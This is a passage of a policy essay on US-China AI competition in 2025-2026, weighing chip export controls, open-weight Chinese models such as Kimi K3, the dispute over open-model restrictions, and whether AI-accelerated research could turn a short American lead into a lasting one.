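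Cybersecurity is a better case for McGuire. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers, with access to Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A defender who gets such a model first can fix flaws before an attacker with a similar one finds them, but this works only if the fixes reach users in time. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that Z.AI's GLM-5.3, an open model six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, could turn Firefox fixes that were public but not yet shipped into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

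Mallaby also objects that the controls may have lost the US a partner. He argues that in 2022 Washington could have treated terrorists and rogue states as the main danger and asked China to help keep the technology from them. McGuire says officials considered this and rejected it. They believed that the US could keep a lasting advantage, that Beijing saw arms control as a device the US had used to defeat the Soviet Union, and that sharing control with China would be far riskier than being ahead. McGuire still favours talks on safety, and recalls that the US and the Soviet Union quietly cooperated on locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. If the lead is only a few months, however, the US may have given up some chance of cooperation for a small advantage, though nobody can know whether China would have agreed.

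### Chinese executives on the shortage

Chinese executives say they need more chips. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng has complained about the chip bans, and according to McGuire, government leaders and Alibaba's managers share his complaint. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge".

This testimony is fairly credible because it gives Washington evidence that the controls work, which in one respect goes against the speakers' interests. Anthropic notes that the people in China who call the controls futile are mostly officials and state media, who may hope to persuade the US to drop them. Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, told Mallaby that linking many weaker chips in a data centre can make up for a lack of the best ones, but he has an interest in saying so because Huawei sells such chips.

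However, complaints about a shortage do not show how much weaker the models are. McGuire himself says that every American AI company names computing power as its greatest need, and those companies face no export controls. A Chinese executive may also prefer to blame Washington for a disappointing model, or may want Beijing to allow more imports.

A reported estimate from Moonshot is more useful because it includes a number. People familiar with the company told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses access to computing abroad. *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents the computing it trains on and prefers foreign suppliers. Its next big model, Kimi K4, might not appear until mid-2027.

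Slower releases would widen the gap even if each new model were as close to the frontier as the last, because a model falls further behind every day until its successor arrives. If a company is $l$ months behind on release day and waits $T$ months between releases, its average lag is

$$l + \frac{T}{2}$$

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind at release. If Moonshot released a model every six months, its average lag would be five months, and if it released one every 12 months, the average would be eight. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns of a gap of up to nine months. Other Chinese companies might release better models between Moonshot's releases, so the country's lag would grow less than Moonshot's. But on this evidence, even a severe loss of chips would add only a few months, well short of the 12 to 24 that Anthropic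 hopes for.

### China without controls

Nobody can observe how China would have developed without export controls. McGuire has "no doubt" that it would have built some of the world's largest data centres with state subsidies. The Foundation for American Innovation expected in 2025 that lifting the controls would send tens of millions of Nvidia's best chips to China, which would then overtake the US. Both may overestimate what Chinese companies could have afforded, given their much smaller revenues.

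Companies outside China can buy American chips freely, so they offer a partial comparison. Amazon released Ergo, the best American open model, in December 2026, and Raschka finds it 177 days behind the frontier, almost twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon may have put less effort into Ergo than Moonshot put into Kimi, but its result shows that plentiful chips do not guarantee a leading model. Still, smooth scaling laws imply that Moonshot's engineers would have built a better model with more compute.

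A better test would follow Chinese companies before and after a sudden change in their computing supply. The November 2026 rule on rented computing may provide such a change. Researchers could compare Moonshot with a company that trains mainly on chips inside China. If Moonshot's lag grew by five months and the other company's by two, the loss of rented chips would be a plausible cause of the extra three months. Private benchmarks would make the comparison more reliable, because companies cannot train on the questions.

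The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that American AI companies tightened their defences against distillation at about the same time. This complicates the test. The Z.AI source blamed these defences for part of the delay so far, and thought the new chip rule might push GLM-5.5 into 2027. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to know how much each company had relied on American models and on rented chips, which the companies have good reason to keep secret.

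## Whether freely downloadable models undo the two-country picture

Amodei's January 2025 essay does not mention that DeepSeek had published the weights of V3 and R1 for anyone to download. Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face found this omission more frustrating than the vague figures on training cost. Asking which of two countries has a model makes little sense if anyone can download it.

### The objection of 2025

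Wolf grants that talk of an arms race could have made sense if DeepSeek and Anthropic had both kept their models closed. Since DeepSeek had given its model away, along with a detailed report on how it was made, he finds the race "artificial". Open source, he writes, "knows no border". A company in Africa or South America could adapt R1 and run it on its own computers without sending data to China. Hugging Face already hosted several hundred models derived from DeepSeek's, and it had started a project to recreate the main thing DeepSeek had held back, its training data for reasoning.

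He also argues that open models make the world less fragile. If all internet traffic had to pass through one company's data centres, a single failure there would stop all of it, and he expects people to depend on AI as heavily as they do on the internet. Many independent providers can run an open model, so it stays available if one of them fails. Governments can also cut off access to closed models. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable model is back*, reports that the US placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable model in 2026 and lifted them around the start of July. No government can recall an open model that a foreign company has already downloaded.

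A post on Hugging Face's community pages, *Why we (don't) need export control* (2025), objects that Amodei's two worlds leave out a third, in which laboratories in many countries reproduce and correct one another's models. It also warns that the controls set a precedent, and that Washington might restrict chips to Europe if a European company threatened the American lead. Yet the post calls it "undeniable" that well-enforced controls can decide between a unipolar world and one with several centres of power, so its dispute with Amodei is mostly about which world is better.

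A Chinese engineer went further in a rebuttal that circulated widely in China and is translated in Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*. The engineer argues that AI spreads through published papers, shared code and common engineering practice, and that it is more like energy or cloud computing than nuclear weapons. Export controls may delay some Chinese breakthroughs, in the engineer's view, but the US will not monopolise AI, and Europe, Japan and India will not be left out. The cloud computing comparison helps Amodei more than the engineer seems to notice, because a few companies own most of the world's cloud computing even though many people know how to build a data centre.

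Jeffrey Ding makes a similar objection to Anthropic's 2026 paper. He reads the paper as assuming one all-American set of chips, software and models and one all-Chinese set, an assumption he calls "fanciful at best" in ChinAI. Perplexity, an American AI search company, lets subscribers use Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and earlier offered a version of R1 retrained to remove Chinese censorship.

### What a downloaded model still needs

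In July 2025, the journalist Alex Kantrowitz asked Amodei whether free models threatened Anthropic's business. In the transcript published by The Singju Post, Amodei calls open source a "red herring" and says it hadn't mattered that DeepSeek was open. He says "it's not free" because somebody still has to host a big model and make it run fast. He adds that published weights differ from source code because people can't read them to see how the model works or improve them together in the usual way. The hundreds of adapted versions of R1 suggest that he understated what outsiders can do with weights. His point about hosting is stronger, and it applies to countries as well as businesses.

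Moonshot's Kimi K3, the largest open model of July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and is a 1.56-terabyte download. Just holding it in memory would take about 20 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes each. SemiAnalysis notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for hosting it. If each chip cost $25,000, one installation would cost $1.6 million. A university or a medium-sized company could afford that, but hardly anyone could host the model at home.

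One installation can serve many users at once, but serving a whole economy takes a great many installations. If each needs $k$ chips, and the US and China have $N_{US}$ and $N_{CN}$ chips of the same kind, the ratio between the numbers of installations they can run is

$$\frac{N_{US}/k}{N_{CN}/k} = \frac{N_{US}}{N_{CN}}$$

With seven to ten times as much computing power as China, the US could run seven to ten times as many copies of a Chinese model, whatever the model's size. Amodei's "country of geniuses" consists of millions of copies working at once, so publishing the weights would not give every nation one.

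A freely downloadable model would still end the unipolar world as Amodei defined it, in which only the US and its allies "have these models". A government that can run only a tenth as many copies still has very powerful AI in any ordinary sense of "have". For some purposes, such as finding a flaw in a power grid's software, a few copies might be enough. Wolf's objection therefore holds against the idea that the US and its allies could be the only ones to have a published model. It is much weaker against Amodei's worry about unequal capacity, because countries with the same file can still differ in how many copies they can run.

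Publishing a model also doesn't keep it out of an arms race. Anthropic reports that the Chinese army is buying systems that use DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks. Other countries' armies can download those models too, but what they can do with them depends on their chips, drones and engineers.

Building a successor takes more than the weights. The weights let a newcomer start from an existing model, and turning V3 into R1 cost only about a twentieth as much as training V3. But a new and better base model needs a full training run, plus data that the developer may not share. NVIDIA, which hosts K3, lists the size of K3's training data and how Moonshot collected it as undisclosed.

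Moonshot published a technical report and parts of its infrastructure. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, the company claims that K3's design gets 2.5 times more intelligence from each unit of compute. Any laboratory can try to copy the design, so it doesn't narrow the gap between laboratories with many chips and those with few. The same is true of DeepSeek's methods.

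### Kimi K3 and other people's chips

Moonshot launched K3 on its own service on 16 July 2026 and released the weights on 27 July. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports that the model trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall but consistently beats the other models tested. Within hours, K3 led WebDev Arena, a blind comparison of models' coding. GenAI Assembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* describes this as the first time an open model had beaten every closed one on such a test.

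Unlike R1, K3 was not especially cheap. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists K3's price as $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and finds that Moonshot did not price it as a discount substitute.

Moonshot soon ran short of chips. TechNode (2026) reports that requests in the first 48 hours brought Moonshot's computing cluster close to capacity, and that the company suspended new consumer subscriptions to protect service for existing customers. This supports Amodei's point about hosting, since Moonshot had one of the best models in the world but could not serve everyone who wanted to pay for it.

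But Moonshot did not have to serve them all itself. On the day the weights came out, Willison (2026) found seven providers already offering K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at Brookings, says in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing weights lets a company "unlock all that extra compute capacity" that others have built. This is the best reply to Amodei's claim that openness doesn't matter, because it means a Chinese company with few chips can win users around the world through American data centres, without buying or smuggling more chips.

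Those data centres do not solve all of China's problems, however. The providers use their chips to run models for customers, not to train Kimi K4, and the Chinese army could hardly rely on American servers to operate its drones. Chan's argument is strongest for the spread of Chinese models abroad, which Anthropic treats as a separate part of the competition, and weakest for the military uses that worry Amodei most.

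The launch also supports Ding's point about mixed systems. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes how the developers of SGLang, free software for running models, worked with engineers from Moonshot and Nvidia so that K3 would run on release day. The version that Nvidia hosts uses Blackwell chips, which US rules keep out of China. So the software and models cross borders, but the hardware comes from a supplier that Washington can control. Ding is right that this is not an all-Chinese system, and its reliance on that supplier helps the argument for chip controls.

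K3's licence restores another barrier between the two countries. A business that sells access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot AI if it and its affiliates took in more than $20 million over any 12 months. Companies that run K3 only for internal use need no agreement. Interconnected, a newsletter, calls the threshold "comically low" because nearly every cloud company that resells models is above it. The newsletter also explains the legal risk of needing an agreement. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has argued that courts might treat downloading a model as an exempt transfer of information, which the government could not easily prohibit. A contract with Moonshot, by contrast, is plainly a business transaction, and the US could block it under existing powers or by putting Moonshot on a sanctions list.

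### If Chinese laboratories stop publishing

Wolf's argument depends on what companies choose to publish, and Anthropic noted in May 2026 that Chinese companies seemed to be closing off their best models. Two months later, Moonshot published what it called its most capable model, but Alibaba has tried offering the most advanced version of its Qwen model only through its own cloud.

Commercial pressures push developers both toward and away from open weights. According to Interconnected, the first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that Moonshot switched to open weights, which made the company known abroad. But when other firms host a free model, they collect revenue that its developer might have earned. Moonshot, which may soon sell shares to the public, wrote its new licence to recover some of that money.

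Chan thinks the shortage of chips is one reason Chinese companies find open weights attractive. If so, American controls have helped to produce the openness that Wolf cites as an argument against the controls. If Moonshot had enough chips to serve everyone itself, it would have less reason to let others run its models. This is speculative, but it means critics can't assume that Chinese companies would publish as much if the US lifted the controls.

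If the best Chinese models become closed, that will meet Wolf's condition for taking the arms race seriously. People would still have their copies of R1 and K3, which nobody can withdraw, but those models would fall further behind each month. Other countries would then have to rent the newest models from American or Chinese companies, or train their own.

### The letter of July 2026

K3 also revived an argument in Washington over whether to restrict Chinese open models. PPC Land, summarising an Axios report of 20 July, says parts of the Trump administration had repeatedly considered doing so. One proposal would have required US companies hosting the models to guarantee the models' security and accept liability for breaches. Officials who feared for innovation had stopped every attempt, but some of them had since left.

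On 24 July a group of companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter urging policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. Jensen Huang shared it in his first post on X. The letter had 25 original signatories, according to The State of AI. PPC Land counted 77 a few days later, and the list eventually passed 250, including Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Google and OpenAI at first abstained but signed over the weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. That left Anthropic as the most prominent holdout. David Sacks, an outside AI adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government "to eliminate their open-source competition".

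Many signatories also had something to gain. Nvidia sells chips to companies that host models, cloud companies rent those chips out, and software firms such as Perplexity save money when they can choose a free model. OpenAI and Google have less obvious motives, since they keep their best models closed. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had told journalists the day before the letter that "having more models is a good thing", but he did not directly oppose a ban.

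Amodei replied on 27 July in a statement on Anthropic's website. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weights models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning their use by American businesses would protect companies like his from competition but would not stop criminals or the Chinese army. He instead proposed tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

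He and the signatories agree on more than the quarrel suggested:

| Question | The letter | Amodei's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Should the US ban open weights? | No | No |
| Do they widen access and competition? | Yes | Yes, at least for some uses |
| What should happen about unlawful distillation? | Targeted legal and commercial measures | The same, aimed at industrial-scale operations |
| Do they make AI safer? | They may, because more people can find and fix flaws | Not necessarily; tests should decide |
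| Does broad access help defenders? | Yes, they need models comparable to attackers' | Perhaps not, especially in biology |
| Should the US sell advanced chips to China? | Not discussed | No |

The signatories take no position on chip export controls, the question that matters most for Amodei's original argument. A company could sign the letter and still support every control he wants.

Amodei argues that a capable model might help someone quickly make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while a defence would take years to deploy even in the best case. The letter's main example is cybersecurity, where defenders can repair software in days or weeks. Both sides may be right about their own example, which is a reason to test for specific dangers rather than make one judgment about all open models.

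### What Amodei now means by leading

In his statement, Amodei describes his main fear as authoritarian governments building models "more powerful than those built by the US". In January 2025 he distinguished instead between having very powerful AI and not having it. The open-weights objection is much weaker against his newer argument. Publishing K3 gives everyone, including the US, access to that model but not to Fable 5, and whoever trains the strongest model can still keep it secret. Amodei thinks the most dangerous model may be one that a Chinese company trains in secret and gives only to the army and the security services.

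He writes that whether Chinese models are open is "irrelevant" to that fear, which seems right. But it does matter to the rest of Anthropic's case, because the company warned in its May paper that cheap Chinese models running in Huawei and Alibaba data centres could give Beijing influence over poorer countries. Open weights make such models easier to adopt, but they also weaken that influence, since a country that runs K3 on its own machines depends less on Beijing than one that rents it from Alibaba.

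American open weights pose a harder problem for him. Huang wrote that the world needs "frontier open models", and the signatories want the US to lead in building open AI. If an American company published the weights of a very powerful model, China would have that model the same day, without using any chips to train it. Export controls would then limit only how many copies China could run and how fast it could build a successor. A unipolar world therefore requires American companies to keep their strongest models closed as well as safe from theft, a condition Amodei does not mention in the original essay. The leading companies have so far met it for commercial reasons.

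Amodei's mandatory tests could come close to banning the strongest open models, though he says he does not want a ban. He concedes that developers find it very difficult to put lasting safeguards on open models or monitor their use, but mentions new training methods that may help. If those methods fail, a test strict enough to catch a model that could help make a biological weapon might let a company sell access to that model but not release it for download. The tests would also bind only developers within the testing government's reach, and he accepts that effective testing would need to be global, with Beijing's agreement.

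## Whether equal AI would favour China, and whether a US lead would last

Amodei predicts that China could pull ahead in a bipolar world, and that in a unipolar world the US and its allies might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. The two predictions are independent, so someone can doubt that equal AI would favour China and still think a US lead is worth having.

### A contest between equals

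If two countries have equally good AI, their other resources decide which is stronger. Amodei thinks China could direct more talent, capital and "focus" to military uses. He also mentions its large industrial base and unspecified "military-strategic advantages". The essay gives no evidence for these claims.

China's industrial base is the most convincing reason to think equal AI would favour it. A model can design a better drone or coordinate a thousand of them, but a factory has to build them, so the same model is more useful to a country with more factories. Anthropic notes that Beijing prioritises "embodied intelligence", meaning AI in robots and other machines.

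The argument from capital is weaker. In May 2026 Anthropic itself wrote that American laboratories have "a colossal capital advantage" and that Chinese ones cannot afford enough computing. Amodei could reply that he meant the resources a government can direct, however much its companies earn. His argument would then depend on how well the Chinese state moves civilian technology into its army.

Jeffrey Ding thinks China is bad at using the same technologies, facilities and people for both industry and defence. In ChinAI he previews a study, due to appear in the journal *Security Studies*, that measures how efficiently countries do this and puts China significantly behind the US. He also thinks the American armed forces probably lead the world in getting private technology firms to help them adopt cloud computing.

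American AI companies also do military work. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* reports that OpenAI had already partnered with Anduril, a weapons company, and that Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete for military contracts. *Why we (don't) need export control* adds that Meta and Anthropic both opened their models to the US government for security and defence uses in November 2024. These examples are evidence against the idea that only China would use AI for military purposes, but they don't show which country would do so more. Ding's study compares the two countries' efficiency, but a less efficient country can still build more weapons.

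None of this evidence concerns factories, so it doesn't weaken Amodei's best reason, which is China's manufacturing base. But China has its factories with or without AI. His argument for "a commanding lead" works only if AI multiplies the value of manufacturing by more than it multiplies the value of what the US is good at, such as software and finance. That may be true if AI makes robots much more capable, but Amodei doesn't argue for it.

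### "Weeks, not years"

When models are equal, the country that puts them to use fastest also gains the most, and Ding has more evidence on this point. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* covers more than ten general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which have many uses across many industries. He finds that they took a long time to spread through economies and armies. Electricity changed armed forces over decades, mainly through communication, transport and logistics and less through spectacular new weapons. China has strong cloud computing companies, but its businesses are half as likely as American ones to use the cloud. Ding calls this a "diffusion deficit", and it suggests that parity in models would favour the US.

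Anthropic, by contrast, claims that governments can put a new model's military abilities into the field "in weeks, not years". Ding checked the source for this claim and found a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where armies have cut the cycle of developing and testing weapons to weeks. He replies that he sees a lot of evidence of hype about AI in drones, and that engineers still have many problems to solve before such drones can work at scale.

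Ding's other counterexample is a team of three engineers at OpenAI who built a software product without writing any of the code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up bad AI output, and their main job became designing the environment in which the AI agents worked. Ding argues that if three AI specialists had to reorganise their work this much, a whole army or economy will need a long time to adapt.

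Both sides may be right about different stages of adoption. An organisation that has never used AI has to change its software, its rules and its staff's habits, which can easily take years. After that, replacing one model with a better one may take days. Anthropic's claim is about new abilities in new models, so it fits an army that has already made those changes. It also fits hacking better than drone warfare, because a hacking unit needs only computers and operators to exploit a software flaw, while a drone swarm needs thousands of drones and people trained to use them.

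One ChinAI reader calls it an "analytical mistake" that Ding barely considers the prospect of AI improving massively in a short time. This is a fair criticism of the historical evidence, because a capable enough AI, unlike electricity, could do much of the work needed to adopt it. But China's lag in cloud computing is recent, and AI would have to overcome it.

Slow adoption would weaken both of Amodei's predictions. If armies need many years to absorb AI, China would gain less from having equal AI, and the US would gain less from being ahead.

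### Hacking and repression

Hacking is the military use of AI that depends least on factories or slow adoption. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had developed a model like Mythos Preview first, the Communist Party would have had first access to a system that can find software flaws and combine them into an attack. Ding grants that this has "some validity", because Chinese rules require companies to report flaws in network products to the government. But he cites a study that finds the rules unclear about who must report and which flaws count, and that doubts whether the responsible ministry could handle so many reports. He is also unconvinced that AI will help attackers more than defenders.

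Anthropic also fears that AI could make repression easier even if China never overtakes anyone. Autocrats have always needed many people to watch and police everyone else, and those people can refuse. AI could take over much of their work. The company cites Xinjiang, where the security services already combine facial recognition, biometric data and communications monitoring, and says that China exports such tools to other autocrats.

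Ding has written about Chinese surveillance for years and shares the concern, but he thinks it is "a big leap" from China keeping pace in AI to entrenched repression around the world. He quotes the internet governance scholars Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who recall that Americans once expected the internet to spread democracy. The internet did not free China, Russia or Iran, and they doubt that a Chinese-style internet would make other governments repressive if they weren't already.

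That seems right about exports, where the buyer's politics matter most. It is less reassuring about China itself, whose government is already willing to use better tools. But chip controls may not help much there, because Xinjiang's system didn't need very powerful AI, and a model a year behind the best American one would still be good enough to read private messages.

### What a lead is worth when AI does the research

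Amodei's hope for a lasting lead depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build smarter AI. A company trains a model, runs many copies of it as researchers, and uses their discoveries to train a better model, which speeds up research further.

A simple model shows what this does to a lead. Let $L$ be the American lead in months, and count progress in months at today's pace. When the US reaches AI that can do research, its progress becomes $s$ times faster. China takes another $L$ months at the old pace to get to the same point. During that time the US advances by $sL$ and China by $L$, so the gap grows to

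$$G = L + sL - L = sL$$

If the US has a 12-month lead and its research runs three times faster than today, the gap grows to 36 months of today's progress. China's research then speeds up as well, and the gap stays that size.

| Lead on the calendar | Gap if s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 5 | s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months, about today's model gap | 3 months | 6 months | 15 months | 30 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
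| 24 months | 2 years | 4 years | 10 years | 20 years |

The model helps make sense of Amodei's comparison of AI three years behind to medieval swordsmen facing US Marines. If he meant three years of progress at today's pace, a 12-month lead would produce that gap once $s$ reached 3.

But in this model a bigger gap does not mean a longer lead, because China still reaches every milestone 12 months after the US, however large $s$ is. Amodei said much the same when he told ChinaTalk that a gap of more than two years "isn't feasible". Such a lead would last only if the US used those months to do something China could not undo, or if American research stayed faster than Chinese research even after both countries had AI researchers.

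Anthropic expects American research to stay faster, because more chips can run more experiments and more AI researchers. If the speed of research grows with the square root of compute, and the US has seven times as much compute as China, American research would be about 2.6 times as fast. If the US were then moving at five times today's pace ($s = 5$), China would be moving at about 1.9 times, and the gap would widen by roughly three months of today's progress every month. The square root is only an assumption, and if doubling the chips hardly speeds up research, most of the advantage disappears. The gap would also shrink if the leader ran out of useful discoveries to make, because its rival could then catch up.

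Copying limits the gap in another way. If China can reproduce any American advance within $c$ months, by theft, distillation or reading published papers, the gap can't exceed

$$G_{\max} = cs$$

With $c$ at 3 and $s$ at 5, the limit is 15 months of today's progress, no matter how many chips each side has. If $s$ doubles but the time it takes to copy halves, the limit stays the same. A laboratory that wants a durable lead therefore has to keep its methods and models secret while its research accelerates, which may be harder when thousands of AI agents have access to its code.

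### How much AI speeds up research so far

The most direct evidence about $s$ comes from OpenAI. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23 percent in March. The results varied widely with the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded in 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but failed three-quarters of those that involved complex code for running models.

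These are success rates, not speeds, but a rough conversion is possible. Suppose AI does a fraction $f$ of all research work instantly, and people do the rest at their usual pace. Research then speeds up by

$$s = \frac{1}{1-f}$$

At 23 percent, $s$ would be 1.3, and at 46 percent it would be 1.9. If AI could do 79 percent of everything, $s$ would be 4.8, but the tasks it fails at hold back the rest.

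The figure of 1.9 is probably too high for now. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, somebody has to check the results, and many research problems take a person far longer than four hours. Experiments also have to wait for chips. But the formula leaves out that agents can try ideas nobody would otherwise have had time for. OpenAI says that "humans are still central to AI development".

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, Cotra and Denain (2026) examined OpenAI's record of its models' log-perplexity, or loss, after pretraining alone. Loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast. Assuming natural logarithms, the probability that a model gives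 to the correct next token used to rise by about 2 percent a year and now rises by about 17 percent.

This doesn't mean that $s$ is 7. Loss also falls when a company uses more chips, and OpenAI may have been catching up on delayed work. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, gw (2026) recalls that OpenAI had failed to scale its pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman described the model released around March 2026 as two years of research coming together. gw thinks OpenAI fixed its problems, applied two years of ordinary human research at once, and then used the chips it had accumulated.

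The figures are consistent with this explanation. If the fast decline lasted from February to November, loss fell by about 0.12 in those nine months, after falling by about 0.08 in the nearly four years before. Averaged over the whole period, the decline is roughly 0.04 a year, about twice the earlier rate, which would still be an acceleration but much less than a sevenfold one.

nostalgebraist (2024) reports in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, an ongoing thread begun that year, that OpenAI's rate of improvement on the Epoch Capabilities Index roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Coding agents, which many people credit for Anthropic's acceleration, were not good enough in 2024 to explain OpenAI's. Since each company sped up only once, nostalgebraist suspects that both accelerations came from training models to reason, which Anthropic did on a large scale later than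 OpenAI. If so, neither acceleration is evidence that AI is speeding up research.

The public evidence fits an $s$ between 1 and 2 better than one of 5 or 10. At that rate, the present lead of about three months equals at most six months of progress at today's pace. But OpenAI's success rate doubled in seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also from METR, finds that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve. Outsiders might therefore not notice a much higher $s$ until some time after it arrived.

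Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who thinks that a very large part of the acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently, not from having more of it. China can copy efficiency gains more easily than it can copy a data centre.

### Whether a lead would buy safety

Amodei wants the US to have a lead partly to allow time for safety work. He told ChinaTalk that a country can stay ahead by speeding itself up or by holding its rival back, but speeding up uses the time the lead was supposed to provide. He prefers export controls to relying on speed alone because they widen the gap without using up that time.

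The US now leads by about three months, so it could pause for only that long before China caught up. Amodei's plan therefore needs a much longer lead than the controls have produced so far.

It also needs American companies to use the time. They compete with one another at least as closely as with China, and a company six weeks ahead of its nearest American rival can't pause for six months just because Chinese companies are further behind. Amodei answers that one law can bind them all. Without such a law in place, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each would promise not to pass a limit until it got better at understanding and monitoring its models. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which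 published its loss curve. Kaplan welcomed the idea but noted that loss doesn't measure the effects of reinforcement learning. A company could make its models much more capable through reinforcement learning without coming any closer to a limit based on loss.

Kaplan also writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". Requiring oversight makes a durable lead harder to get, because it takes people's time, and the formula for $s$ shows that the parts of research people still do limit its speed. A laboratory that checks its AI researchers' work will have a lower $s$ than one that doesn't, so the lead Amodei hopes for would grow fastest under conditions that his own company considers unsafe.

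In ChinAI, Ding doubts that a large American lead makes AI safer. He cites a mathematical model of AI races by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues, in which adding competitors can increase or reduce the danger. That result concerns the number of competitors, so it is weak evidence about the size of a lead. Ding has a stronger point about cooperation with China on safety, which Anthropic says it wants. He thinks tighter chip controls will make this harder, especially if an agreement relies on features built into chips to verify that each side is complying. If China had moved to its own chips, it would have to let foreigners inspect them. He accepts that the controls might still be worth it, provided their supporters acknowledge this drawback.

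Amodei expects little from cooperation. As he understood it, Chinese officials showed little interest when the US sent a delegation to discuss AI safety. He guessed that an agreement might make things 10 percent safer, which would make it worth having. He thought only very convincing evidence of danger to everyone could achieve more. Anthropic argues that talks will go best when the US is far ahead. But a government that expects to negotiate from weakness may prefer to catch up first. If Beijing thinks this way, announcing the goal of a commanding lead speeds up the race.

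### A threatened rival

The prospect of a permanent lead also gives the weaker side a reason to strike before it loses the chance. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, make this case in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect rivals to sabotage any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance, by means ranging from covert cyberattacks on its AI projects to physical strikes on its data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

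The danger grows with $s$. A country 12 months behind loses little by waiting if research continues at today's pace, but if American research is about to run ten times faster, that country faces a gap of ten years of progress within a year, and sabotage may look less risky than doing nothing. Anthropic quotes a Chinese analyst who reacted to Mythos Preview by writing that the other side had "a fully automatic Gatling gun" while China was still sharpening swords. Anthropic uses the remark to show how far ahead the US is, but it also shows how a lead of a few months can look to people in the country that is behind.

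Sabotage may deter less reliably than nuclear weapons do. A government can see a missile launch, but it may not be able to tell a decisive training run from an ordinary one, and its rival can copy models to many sites. These uncertainties make the threat of sabotage less credible and a mistaken attack more likely. Beijing would also have to risk war to carry out the threat.

Anthropic expects an "overwhelming AI advantage" to be a powerful deterrent to aggression. That could be true once the advantage exists, but the months when it is forming are dangerous, because China could still prevent it and would know that it might not be able to later. If the US believed that its lead was temporary, it might also be tempted to settle disputes such as the one over Taiwan while it was ahead.

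Amodei told ChinaTalk that he wants the US to negotiate from strength, arrange international governance of AI and let everyone benefit. He said the plan is not to "crush our adversaries", which he doubts would work. His plan would reassure Beijing only if Chinese leaders believed that a US with a decisive advantage would keep its promise. They would have little means of enforcing it, and a later American president might see no reason to honour it.

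### Whose lead it would be

404 Media objects that Amodei offers a choice between an all-powerful American AI and an all-powerful Chinese one. The writer would choose the American "AI dystopia" if forced, but asks why people can't decide not to turn AI into a weapon, starting with their own companies. This doesn't answer Amodei's worry about what China would do if Americans held back, but it does point to a gap in his essay. He explains why Beijing should not have unmatched power but doesn't explain what would restrain Washington.

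Anthropic later wrote that responsibility for AI should rest with democratically elected governments. A month after that, it disagreed sharply with the US government over an export control directive. The directive, which Anthropic received on 12 June 2026, barred all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the order covered foreigners inside the US and the company's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

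The letter did not specify the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way round Fable's safeguards. It replied that the demonstration it had seen exposed only a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. In Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), a senior official instead blamed the company's response to the government's concerns. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the order the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced models. The order came ten days after Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary vetting of such models before release.

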